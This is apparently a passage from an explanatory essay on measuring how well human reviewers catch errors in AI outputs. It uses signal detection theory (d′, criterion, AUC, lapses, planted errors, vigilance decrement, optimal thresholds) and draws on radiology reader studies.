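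Response times could substitute for ratings, since people tend to take longer over decisions they are unsure of. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* analysed visual detection tasks and found an average d_a of 1.36 from response times, close to the 1.43 from confidence ratings. Many review systems already log the time spent on each case. But a caseworker's time also depends on the length of the file and on interruptions, so an organisation should check the method against ratings before relying on it.

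When reviewers have given no confidence ratings, an analyst can fit one summary ROC curve through their separate pairs of H and F. *Docs are ROCs (2020)* recommends this for groups of doctors and relates each doctor's position along the curve to how aggressive or risk-averse they are. The curve describes the group's typical performance, but it can't show whether any particular reviewer would move along it.

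### AUC, partial AUC or the actual decisions

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output looks more suspect to the reviewer than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A's AUC is 0.79, measured as the area under straight lines joining the five points and the two corners.

For bell curves there is also a formula:

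**AUC = Φ(d_a/√2)**

Here Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. The fitted z-ROC line gives A an AUC of 0.80, slightly higher than the AUC from the straight segments, which miss a little of the area under the true curve. An analyst who had only A's approve/reject decisions and assumed equal widths would use d′ instead and predict an AUC of 0.90.

AUC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate from 0 to 1, including many at which no organisation would operate. More than 60% of A's area lies to the right of the last measured point, where A would reject at least 47% of correct outputs. The region up to a false-alarm rate of 7%, where most reviewing takes place, contributes less than 4% of the area.

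A reviewer D with the same AUC as A but equally wide curves would have a d′ of 1.14. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, D catches 18% of wrong outputs and A catches 40%. At 47%, D is slightly ahead, with 85% to A's 82%. Their ROC curves cross, so the equal areas don't show that A catches more than twice as many wrong outputs in the range that matters.

Partial AUC counts only the area within a chosen range of false-alarm rates. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the average hit rate over that range. For false-alarm rates up to 7%, this average is 40% for A and 23% for D. The drawback is that the choice of range can change which reviewer scores higher. It is best to set the range before seeing the data, with its upper limit at the highest false-alarm rate the organisation could accept.

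A more basic objection to AUC is that it depends on ratings that may have no consequences. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, examined a study in which ten radiologists looked for polyps in scans of 107 patients, with and without computer assistance. They chose five of the radiologists to illustrate the problems. With assistance, one of the five detected polyps in a larger share of the patients who had them (up 21 percentage points) and wrongly reported polyps in a larger share of those who did not (up 15 points), and this radiologist's AUC fell. Another found no more of the patients with polyps and raised slightly fewer false alarms, yet had one of the largest gains in AUC.

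The ratings caused much of the trouble. Radiologists scored only suspected polyps, so patients with no suspected polyps received a default score of zero, and only 15% to 47% of patients shaped each of the five curves. One radiologist had only two false positives, with scores of 40 and 50. When Mallett and colleagues changed both scores to 70, the AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.96. It should not have risen, because making healthy patients look more suspicious can't improve the separation between healthy and ill patients. It rose because the software had fitted a smooth curve to almost no data and extrapolated the rest.

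Mallett and colleagues chose these five radiologists because they showed the problems clearly, so we can't use their study to estimate how often AUC is misleading. A scale that makes reviewers rate every output, including the ones they approve without hesitation, would avoid the default zeros. Counting how often each reviewer uses each step is an easy way to check that the scale is working.

Even well-behaved ratings can improve without much change in reviewers' decisions. In Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, six radiologists used archived images to score 258 breast lesions from −100 (definitely benign) to +100 (definitely malignant), and separately decided whether each patient needed a biopsy or further tests. AI assistance significantly raised the AUC, from 0.921 to 0.953, but did not significantly change the decisions. The radiologists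 recommended further tests for 94.2% of cancers without AI and 96.3% with it, and correctly recommended none for 64.0% of benign lesions without AI and 71.6% with it. The interval for the change in benign lesions ran from a slight loss to a gain of nearly 16 points.

One radiologist's AUC barely changed, from 0.944 to 0.952, but the share of benign lesions for which the radiologist recommended further tests rose from 25% to 36%. In a clinic, that change would mean unnecessary tests for more patients, and AUC alone would not have shown it.

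An organisation that wants to know how many errors get past review should start with H and F from the actual approve/reject decisions. Ratings then help to predict the effect of a different threshold and to check whether an apparent change in d′ is real. AUC is most useful when the threshold is still undecided, or when the organisation will use the ratings themselves, for instance to send the most doubtful approvals to a second reviewer.

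### Comparing conditions with many reviewers and many cases

An AUC from one reviewer and one batch of outputs is weak evidence about whether a new review screen would help other reviewers with other outputs. Radiologists have a standard design for this problem, the multi-reader multi-case study. In its usual, fully crossed form, every reader judges every case under both conditions being compared, with several weeks between sessions so that they forget the cases. Reviewers of benefit decisions could likewise judge the same verified outputs on an old screen and a new one.

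The readers are a sample of the people who might do the job, and the cases are a sample of those that might come up. The reviewer and case effects in the probit regression allow for both when the data are approve/reject decisions. For AUC, the usual tool is the Obuchowski–Rockette model, which Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, set out as

**AUC_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij**

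for reader j in condition i. Here μ is the overall average, and τ_i is the effect of the condition, which the study wants to measure. R_j is how much better or worse this reader is than others. The interaction (τR)_ij allows a new screen to help some readers more than others, and ε_ij is the error that arises from having only these cases and from the reader's own inconsistency.

Because everyone judges the same cases, the errors are correlated. A batch with unusually subtle errors lowers every AUC in the study. The model therefore includes three covariances: Cov1 for the same reader in different conditions, Cov2 for different readers in the same condition, and Cov3 for different readers in different conditions. For two conditions and r readers, the variance of the average difference in AUC is

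**(2/r) · [σ²_τR + σ²_ε − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]**

where σ²_τR is the variance of the interaction and σ²_ε that of the error.

The variance of R_j does not appear because each reader is compared with themselves, so differences in general skill cancel out. Adding cases shrinks σ²_ε and the covariances but not σ²_τR, because more cases provide no information about how a screen affects people outside the study. Adding readers shrinks the contribution of σ²_τR but leaves a remainder of about 2(Cov2 − Cov3), because more readers can't correct for an unrepresentative batch of cases.

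Hillis and Schartz show how much this matters. Using data from five radiologists who compared two kinds of MRI scan, they calculated how many cases a new five-reader study would need for an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05.

| Whom and what the conclusion covers | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Similar readers and similar cases | 213 |
| Only these five readers, but similar cases | 126 |
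| Similar readers, but only these cases | 166 |

The smaller numbers of cases support only narrower conclusions. An organisation that will only ever employ these five reviewers could reasonably use 126 cases, but one that plans to give the screen to hundreds of people should not. For the broadest conclusion, 170 cases would be enough with six readers, but even 2,000 would be too few with three. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any claim about readers in general.

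The older Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method leaves out one case at a time, recalculates each reader's AUC, and uses the change to give that case a "pseudo-value" for its contribution to the AUC. An ordinary analysis of variance then separates the variation among readers from the variation among cases. In a fully crossed study, the method is equivalent to a version of the Obuchowski–Rockette model. Researchers still use it, for example in *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, which tested AI assistance for cardiologists.

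### A reader study of AI assistance

In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) asked 13 American physicians to look for eight kinds of abnormality in 750 ultrasound images, of which 250 contained one. Each physician judged every image with and without an AI system, at least 28 days apart, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Experts had set the ground truth by majority vote.

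| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.689 | 0.909 |
| Abnormal images correctly identified | 54.2% | 88.5% |
| Normal images correctly identified | 80.7% | 87.9% |
| Average time per image | 40 seconds | 23 seconds |

The 95% interval for the gain in AUC, 0.185 to 0.253, allows for variation among both readers and cases. It may be too narrow, because the study analyzed the 750 images individually although they came from only 287 examinations. Some of the researchers also work for Sonio, which makes the software. But the gain is so large that neither problem is likely to account for it.

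The study treats the abnormality as the signal. Any comparison with unaided reading must do this, because a physician working alone has no AI output to reject. The study's figures on the AI's mistakes allow a rough conversion to an analysis in which the AI's error is the signal. The AI was wrong on about 12% of images, and the physicians overruled it for 30% of the abnormalities it missed and about a quarter of its false positives. Subtracting these cases from the overall results suggests that they also overruled 4% or 5% of its correct outputs. These rates give a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 1.2.

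Without the AI, the physicians' d′ for detecting abnormalities was about 1.0. Their ability to recognise the AI's errors was thus about what the contingent criterion model predicts from their unaided skill at reading the images. With the AI, their diagnostic d′ rose to 2.4, but the AI alone had a d′ of about 2.5, so most of the improvement in AUC seems to have come from following a system that was usually right. This is why a large gain in AUC is not evidence that people catch a system's mistakes. These conversions are approximate because the paper's percentages for the AI's errors do not quite add up.

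Kwon and colleagues found a similar result in the breast ultrasound study. For the 33 lesions that the AI misclassified, the median number of radiologists who judged the lesion correctly fell from three of six without the AI to two of six with it.

### Rejecting an output for the right reason

All the measures so far give a reviewer credit for rejecting a wrong output, whatever the reason. A caseworker might reject a benefit decision because the address looks odd, when the address is correct and the income figure is wrong. The rejection counts as a hit, but if the caseworker "corrects" the address and resubmits the case, the income figure will still be wrong.

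In perception experiments, people sometimes sense that something is wrong without knowing what it is. In *Finding cancer in mammograms (2018)*, people saw mammograms for a fraction of a second, said whether a mass was present and then pointed to where it was. When dense breast tissue was shown for 250 milliseconds, those who had correctly reported a mass put it in roughly the right place only about 20% of the time, against 9% by chance. Reviewers have far longer to look than the people in this experiment did.

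Localisation methods count a hit only if the observer identifies the actual error. The simplest is the localisation ROC, or LROC, in which the observer marks the most suspicious place in each case and rates their confidence. The horizontal axis is still the false-alarm rate, but the vertical axis is the share of abnormal cases that the observer both detected and located correctly. In *Examining the Influence of Digital Phantom Models in Virtual Imaging Trials (2024)*, for example, three observers marked the most likely position of a small lesion in each simulated breast image and rated it on a four-point scale.

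Suppose A names the real error in 28 of the 40 wrong outputs that A rejects. The ordinary hit rate is 0.40 and the localised one is 0.28. Putting 0.28 into the formula for d′ would give a meaningless result. Someone who rejects half of all outputs at random and picks one of ten fields at random as the error has a localised hit rate of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50, which would give a d′ of −1.64 instead of zero. Guessing also gives an area under the LROC curve of much less than 0.5. Localised rates should be reported alongside the ordinary d′ and d_a, not used in place of H to calculate them.

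LROC allows one mark per case, which is too few for a ten-page summary with three errors. Free-response ROC (FROC) lets the reviewer mark as many places as they like and rate each one. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of abnormalities outside the colon on CT scans, explains that the vertical axis is the share of all true abnormalities that the observer marked, and the horizontal axis is the average number of false marks per case. That average has no upper limit, so an ordinary AUC does not exist.

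The alternative version, AFROC, restores a scale from 0 to 1 by using only the highest-rated false mark in each case. The area under that curve is roughly the probability that a real error gets a higher rating than the most suspicious-looking correct passage in another output. The software package JAFROC calculates this area and can treat both observers and cases as samples, as the multi-reader methods do. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* lists reader studies behind Japanese product approvals, some of which give an AUC and others a "figure of merit", the general name that localisation researchers use for areas of this kind. Published results need careful reading because a score of 0.75 does not necessarily mean the same thing on both measures.

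Localisation requires more detailed ground truth, because somebody has to record where each error is and decide how close a mark must be. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* counts a mark as correct if it is within the radius of the lesion. For a document, the reviewer might have to pick the right field or sentence. Some errors, such as a missing fact or an unfair selection of candidates, have no location. For these, reviewers can choose a reason from a fixed list, as long as it also includes plausible wrong reasons, so that picking the right one shows they understood the error.

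## Telling a lenient reviewer from an inattentive one

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer looks at every output. A reviewer with a long queue may approve some outputs without looking, and each such approval is a lapse. Lapses can look like extreme leniency because both produce approvals, but lapses distort d′ as well as c.

Reviewer C from the first example has a d′ of about 1.80 and a c of about 0, so C rejects about 81.6% of the wrong outputs they examine and 18.4% of the correct ones. Suppose C now examines only 30% of cases, picked without regard to content, and approves the rest. The hit rate becomes 0.30 × 0.816 = 0.245 and the false-alarm rate 0.30 × 0.184 = 0.055. The standard formulas then give an apparent d′ of about 0.91 and a c of about 1.14. An analyst would report that C had lost half their ability to recognise errors and had also become lenient, although C judges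 each examined case exactly as before.

In general,

**H = q·h**

**F = q·f**

where q is the share of cases the reviewer examines, and h and f are the hit and false-alarm rates among those cases. This is a mixture model, because the record mixes real judgements with lapses.

Lapses in attention reduce H and F by the same proportion, whereas a more lenient threshold usually reduces F by a much larger proportion than H. If C examined every output but became lenient enough to catch only 24.5% of the wrong ones, F would fall to 0.6%, d′ would stay at 1.80 and c would be 1.59. With 100 wrong and 900 correct outputs, about four-fifths of the lenient C's rejections would be justified, compared with one-third for C when either inattentive or fully attentive.

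The difference matters when trying to help C catch more errors. If C is inattentive, training that raised C's d′ from 1.80 to 3.00 would lift C's hit rate only from 24.5% to 28%, and the hit rate cannot pass 30% until C examines more cases.

### Why one pair of rates is not enough

H and F are two numbers, but the model has three unknowns: q, and the d′ and c for examined cases. Every row of the next table gives H = 0.245 and F = 0.055.

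| Share examined (q) | h | f | d′ when examining | c when examining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 1.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 1.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 1.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 2.81 | −0.63 |

The reviewer could be diligent but have little skill, or be highly skilled but skip three-quarters of the work. The only limit on q is that it cannot be lower than H, because h cannot exceed 1. Collecting more decisions of the same kind makes H and F more precise but does not help determine which row describes the reviewer.

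If the reviewer sometimes rejects outputs without reading them, there is a fourth unknown, g, the share of unexamined outputs that they reject. This adds (1 − q)·g to both H and F. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley use a model of this kind in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* and point out that yes-or-no data don't contain enough information to estimate it. When approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written reason, g is probably close to zero, and the examples below assume that it is.

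### Planting errors that nobody could overlook

The most direct way to estimate q is to plant errors, such as a future date of birth, that are so obvious that anyone who examined the case would reject it. For these errors h is 1, so the rejection rate equals q.

Suppose an organisation plants 50 such errors among C's cases and C rejects 15. The estimate of q is 15/50 = 0.30. Dividing C's ordinary rates by this estimate gives h = 0.245/0.30 = 0.816 and f = 0.055/0.30 = 0.184, which recovers the d′ of 1.80 and the c of 0.

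With only 50 planted errors, q could plausibly be as high as 0.44. C's d′ when examining would then be 1.29, still well above the apparent 0.91. There is no useful upper limit on d′, because d′ climbs steeply as q approaches H. A small test can therefore show that C is skipping cases, but it gives only a rough idea of C's skill when examining a case.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in the output of AI agents and treats each miss as direct evidence of degraded judgement. A miss is weaker evidence if the planted error is subtle, since an attentive reviewer might miss it too. The organisation should first test the plain errors on people it has asked to read every case. If those readers miss 10% of them, the rejection rate will understate q.

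The method also assumes that reviewers skip wrong and correct outputs equally often. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. If a system is usually right when confident, a reviewer who skips those cases will examine a larger share of the wrong outputs than of the correct ones. At a system error rate of 10%, C could examine 30% of all cases by reading 60% of the wrong outputs and 27% of the correct ones. With the same amount of reading, C would then catch 49% of errors instead of 24.5%. Planted errors should therefore carry the confidence scores that real errors usually have.

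Reviewers also vary in how thoroughly they examine a case. A reviewer who only glances at the screen may catch an impossible date but miss any error that requires opening the file, so the rejection rate for plain errors is an upper limit on how often the reviewer reads a case properly. Asking reviewers how carefully they read cannot replace the test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people working with AI, some participants' accounts suggested that their oversight had slackened without their noticing. Others stayed busy in the interaction without thinking about its content.

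### What lapses do to a ROC curve

Confidence ratings can reveal lapses in attention even when no errors have been planted. Suppose reviewer C, who is inattentive, uses the same six-step scale as reviewer A and rates every unread output "certainly approve".

| Steps counted as rejections | H | F | Apparent d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.020 | 1.16 |
| 1–2 (actual decisions) | 0.245 | 0.055 | 0.91 |
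| 1–3 | 0.280 | 0.115 | 0.62 |
| 1–4 | 0.295 | 0.185 | 0.36 |
| 1–5 | 0.299 | 0.245 | 0.16 |

H levels off just below 0.30 while F keeps rising. On a perfectly fine-grained scale, both rates would reach q once every examined case counted as a rejection. Only lapses would remain, and these are equally likely for wrong and correct outputs, so the rest of the ROC curve is a straight line from (q, q) to (1, 1).

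Every reviewer's curve ends in a straight segment, because it joins the last measured point to the corner, so that segment alone doesn't show that C skipped any outputs. The stall in H is better evidence. If C had read everything and 70% of the errors were undetectable, C would doubt those errors as often as correct outputs, and H would keep rising along with F.

The five points supply ten numbers, enough to estimate q together with d′ and the five thresholds. There is also a quick check that needs no model. If a reviewer always rates unread outputs "certainly approve", lapses can explain no more misses than the number of wrong outputs with that rating. Reviewer A gave it to 18 of 100 wrong outputs, so lapses can explain at most 18 of A's 60 misses. The check fails if the reviewer disguises lapses by varying the ratings.

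### Grading errors from subtle to plain

A psychometric function shows how often a person reports a signal as the signal gets stronger. For a reviewer, it is the share of outputs rejected at each level of obviousness:

**P(reject) = q·Φ((x − k)/τ)**

Here x is how obvious the error is, k is the reviewer's threshold and τ is the amount of noise in their impressions. As x grows, Φ approaches 1 and the curve levels off at q. Gyles and colleagues explain that each fault changes the curve differently. A different threshold moves it sideways, lower sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses lower its upper limit. Random rejections of unread outputs would raise its lower limit.

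The next table compares three reviewers who each catch 24.5% of typical errors, which have an obviousness of 1.8. Reviewer C is inattentive, while the other two examine every case.

| Obviousness of the error | Lenient | Less able | Inattentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct output) | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 7% | 14% | 16% |
| 1.8 (typical error) | 24.5% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 3 | 69% | 47% | 29% |
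| 4 | 93% | 66% | 30% |
| 6 | 100% | 92% | 30% |

The less able reviewer and the inattentive one have the same H and F for typical errors, so the standard analysis gives each reviewer a d′ of 0.91 and a c of 1.14. Their results differ only on more obvious errors, so if the test set had none, the analyst would have to guess where the curve levels off.

When errors have no natural scale, an analyst can compare types of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Participants caught 82% of the figures with errors such as confused digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

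If participants accepted every figure they did not examine, they must have examined at least 82% of the figures. Inattention would then explain little of why they caught only 31% of the rule errors, because even if they examined exactly 82% of the figures, they caught only 38% of the rule errors they examined. This conclusion depends partly on the assumption about unexamined figures. If participants rejected half of those at random, they could have examined as few as 64% of the figures, though they would then have caught an even smaller share of the rule errors they examined.

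Review times can support a signal detection analysis but not replace it. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study sped up from 71 seconds per table to 48, yet time on the task was almost uncorrelated with accuracy.

### Why detection declines over a long watch

Psychologists have faced the same ambiguity in people who watch for rare signals. In 1948 Norman Mackworth reported that observers watching a clock hand for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the long dispute over why this happens. Observers might become less able to recognise signals, require stronger evidence before reporting one, or stop watching some of the time.

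In the early 1960s, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory argued that observers adopt a stricter threshold for reporting during a watch. For a reviewer, that means a higher c and more approvals. In their 1965 experiments, d′ showed no sign of falling. Swets reached a similar view in 1977 after reviewing about 30 further studies. The threshold consistently became stricter, and this change was often enough to explain the whole decline in detection, while the significant falls in d′ were only about 20%. One explanation is that observers start by expecting too many signals and adjust when few appear.

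Other researchers did find lower sensitivity. In 1963, J. Mackworth and Taylor reported that d′ fell when observers watched for brief pauses in a moving clock hand. Raja Parasuraman later concluded that d′ falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found the decline in a wider range of tasks. Sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 on a standardised scale across 138 conditions from 42 studies.

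In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many such falls in measured d′ are artefacts, because observers in modern vigilance tasks make hardly any false alarms. Suppose an observer with a true d′ of 4 sees 200 non-signals an hour and becomes stricter, so that the hit rate drops from 84% to 50%. The observer will most likely make no false alarms in either hour, and the log-linear correction then sets the false-alarm rate at 0.0025 for both. Measured d′ falls from 3.8 to 2.8, although only the observer's threshold has changed.

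In the experiment by Thomson and colleagues, people watched for the names of four-legged animals. Some lists also contained other animals, which drew more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers analysed all the words together, but not when they compared the four-legged animals only with the other animals. Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, replied that this experiment was unsuitable for measuring changes in sensitivity and bias. Klein and Feltmate accept that rare false alarms can produce spurious losses of sensitivity, but they think it is unwarranted to rule out real losses in all vigilance tasks.

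In 1963 Jerison and Pickett suggested the third explanation, that observers sometimes decide not to attend to the display. Klein and Feltmate note that a period without any responses would be hard to distinguish from a stricter threshold combined with lower sensitivity, which is the pattern in C's apparent d′ and c.

Psychometric functions have recently made it possible to test the three explanations together. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared 99 people's performance in the first and last parts of a visual task and found evidence for all three. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, then applied the method to existing data from 553 people doing a different task. They found changes in threshold and lapses but not in sensitivity.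 They suggested that McCarley and Yamani's participants had gradually forgotten the standard for comparison, while their perception had not worsened.

McCarley has since found stronger evidence against a loss of sensitivity. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026), he and his colleagues gave 356 participants a fast, visually noisy task designed to provoke such a loss. Participants' thresholds became stricter and their lapses increased, but the data were decisive evidence against a fall in sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study and attributed its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model.

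Some recent work still reports large falls in d′. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) found one over an 18-minute task, and a smaller fall among people who received feedback. But it calculated d′ from hit and false-alarm rates, so more frequent lapses in attention could account for some of the fall. Feedback might then have helped by reducing these lapses.

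This evidence increasingly favours explanations based on thresholds and lapses, but it comes from simple displays that change every few seconds or faster. Gyles and colleagues used a task slightly closer to checking figures. For 12 minutes, 180 people judged every 1.5 seconds whether four numbers indicated normal or malicious network activity. Estimated lapses rose from 5% to 7%, but sensitivity improved and the hit rate hardly changed.

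*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the decisions of 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women at their own pace. The signal was cancer, and no AI was involved. Over 200 consecutive cases, the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, while cancer detection did not fall significantly.

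Lapses alone could not produce that result. They would have reduced cancer detection by about 30%, matching the fall in recalls, but the largest fall within the study's 95% interval is about 21%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss a Norwegian study that found a similar mismatch over the first 100 cases, where detected cancers fell by 5% and false alarms by 19%. They attribute both results to a stricter threshold for recall.

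Like these experts, reviewers of AI outputs set their own pace, but they also have a proposed answer that they can accept unread. Beck and colleagues' participants had such an answer too, but ten tables are too few to show what happens over a working day. An organisation can find out by planting obvious and subtle errors throughout whole shifts. If reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors in the first hour and 70% in the last, they have started to skip cases. If they miss only the subtle ones, they are still checking cases, and the false-alarm rate can help show whether their threshold or their sensitivity has changed.

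## Judging whether a reviewer approves too readily

To judge whether a reviewer approves too readily, an analyst has to compare the reviewer's criterion with the best one for the error rate of the outputs and the harm each kind of mistake does. In the first example, 90% of the outputs Reviewer A sees are correct, so A should want good evidence before rejecting one. A's c of 1.15 may therefore be appropriate, even though it looks like a strong bias towards approval.

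### The best threshold

Suppose A is looking at an output that has a probability w of being wrong. Approving it has an expected cost of w times the cost of a missed error. Rejecting it has an expected cost of 1 − w times the cost of a false rejection. A should reject when approving has the higher expected cost, which is when

w/(1 − w) > cost of a false rejection / cost of a missed error

By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left equal P(wrong)/P(correct) for the system as a whole, multiplied by the height of the wrong-output curve at that point and divided by the height of the correct-output curve. At the threshold, this ratio of heights is β. Setting the two sides equal gives the best value of β:

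**β\* = [P(correct)/P(wrong)] × [cost of a false rejection/cost of a missed error]**

Since ln β = c·d′, the best criterion is

**c\* = ln β\*/d′**

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits the formula for β\* to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. The paper adds that the idea of calculating a best threshold was still little known or used.

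The cost of a mistake is how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one for the same output. Suppose a colleague spends €5 worth of time on every rejected output, and a wrong output that slips through costs €105 to put right. Rejecting the wrong output would have cost €5 anyway, so the missed error costs €100. A false rejection costs €5, so the ratio is 20 to 1. The formula uses only this ratio, so an organisation that cannot price either mistake needs to know only how many times worse one is than the other.

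The halfway point is best only when the error rate and the costs cancel out. In the factory experiment by Douer and Meyer, 40% of the items were defective and the payoffs made the best unaided β 1. A missed defect must therefore have counted 1.5 times as much as a false alarm.

For A, P(correct)/P(wrong) is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

| A missed error costs | β\* | c\* | Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | Correct outputs rejected (of 900) |
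|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as a false rejection | 9 | 1.22 | 37 | 15 |
| Ten times as much | 0.9 | −0.06 | 83 | 180 |

If a missed error and a false rejection do equal harm, A's criterion of 1.15 is almost ideal. A makes 78 mistakes per 1,000 outputs (60 misses and 18 false rejections), and the best criterion would also produce about 78. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false rejection, A is far too lenient. A's mistakes then do as much harm as 618 false rejections, compared with 349 at the best criterion.

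### The cost ratio implied by A's decisions

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate how a reviewer weighs the two kinds of error. A's β is 7.98, and 9/7.98 is about 1.1, so A behaves as if a missed error were about 1.1 times as bad as a false rejection. A manager may find this ratio easier to judge than a c of 1.15. It is clearly too low in the earlier example, where a missed error means a family loses its benefits. With 100 wrong and 900 correct outputs, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.7 because of sampling error.

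These figures assume equally wide curves, which A's confidence ratings contradict. The ratings also provide a way to find the best threshold without assuming any curves. Rejecting the outputs with a given rating is worthwhile if the errors caught outweigh the correct outputs lost.

| A's rating | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Share wrong | Worth rejecting if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
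| Certainly reject | 25 | 6 | 81% | 0.24 false rejections |
| Probably reject | 15 | 12 | 56% | 0.8 |
| Approve, with serious doubts | 12 | 45 | 21% | 3.75 |
| Approve, with some doubts | 14 | 110 | 11% | 7.9 |
| Probably approve | 16 | 247 | 6% | 15.4 |
| Certainly approve | 18 | 480 | 4% | 26.7 |

A rejects the outputs in the first two rows, which is the best choice for any cost ratio between 0.8 and 3.75. At a ratio of 10, A should also reject the outputs in the next two rows. That would reduce the total harm from 618 to 513, a smaller improvement than the equal-width model predicts.

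The implied ratio describes how A behaves, which may differ from what A believes about the costs. If A thought that only 1% of outputs were wrong, the same β would imply a ratio of about 12, and A might have a sensible view of the costs but a mistaken view of the system. Lapses also distort the ratio. When Reviewer C examines only 30% of cases, C appears to treat a missed error as about three times as bad as a false rejection, but the ratio is about nine in the cases C examines.

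Reviewers' beliefs about how often the system errs matter most when the data come from a test with added errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of 1.13 and a c of 0.72. The implied cost ratio is about 1.4 if the experts expected errors as often as they occurred in the test (312 of 1,272 judgements), but more than 8 if they expected only 5% of the ratings to be wrong. To interpret the ratio, an analyst should ask reviewers how often they think the system errs.

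### Why the best criterion depends on ability

Sensitivity (d′) and criterion are separate measurements, but the best criterion (c\*) depends on d′. The next table shows c\* at a system error rate of 10%.

| Reviewer's d′ | Equal costs | Missed error costs 10 times as much | Missed error costs 50 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.39 | −0.21 | −3.43 |
| 1.0 | 2.20 | −0.11 | −1.71 |
| 1.8 | 1.22 | −0.06 | −0.95 |
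| 3.0 | 0.73 | −0.04 | −0.57 |

Locke and Robinson (2021) explain in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* that the better people can tell two things apart, the more they should trust what they perceive and the less bias they need. A reviewer who can barely tell correct outputs from incorrect ones has to rely mainly on the algorithm's error rate and the consequences of each kind of mistake.

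With equal costs, a reviewer with a d′ of 0.5 should have a criterion of about 4.4, which means rejecting roughly 2 in 100,000 wrong outputs. In practice, the best policy is to approve everything, which produces 100 mistakes per 1,000 outputs. Adopting A's criterion of 1.15 would increase this to 154. If a supervisor saw an extreme approval bias and persuaded the reviewer to move to the halfway point, the reviewer would make 401 mistakes per 1,000 outputs.

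If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false rejection, the same weak reviewer becomes useful. Approving everything does as much harm as 1,000 false rejections and rejecting everything does as much as 900, while the reviewer's best threshold reduces the harm to 758. If a missed error does 50 times as much harm, the reviewer should reject almost everything, so the organisation should not release outputs on this person's approval.

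A manager who sets one target value of c for a whole team will therefore give most of its members the wrong target. A better instruction is to reject any output whose chance of being wrong exceeds a fixed level. The first inequality sets this level at 1/(1 + R), where R is how many times worse a missed error is than a false rejection. For R = 10, the level is 1/11, or about 9%, whatever the reviewer's ability. However, the instruction requires reviewers to judge probabilities reasonably well.

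### People adjust too little

People do not usually adopt the best threshold, even in experiments that tell them the payoffs. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) reviews a large body of research in which people adjusted their thresholds too little to the frequency of signals and to the payoffs. Researchers named this "sluggish beta". It appeared in early laboratory work and later in visual inspection, the reading of dental images, quality control and military target detection.

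In an example from Locke and Robinson, people had to tell a high tone from a low one, and earned four times as much for correctly identifying the high one. With a d′ of 3.5, the best threshold was 0.40 from the halfway point, in the direction that favoured answering "high". Participants without symptoms of anxiety or low mood moved their threshold only 0.13 in that direction on average, and those with symptoms moved theirs 0.05 the other way.

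One possible reason is that a small shortfall adds few mistakes. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, moving A's threshold from 1.22 to 0.90 would raise the number of mistakes per 1,000 outputs only from 78 to 82, a difference A would hardly notice.

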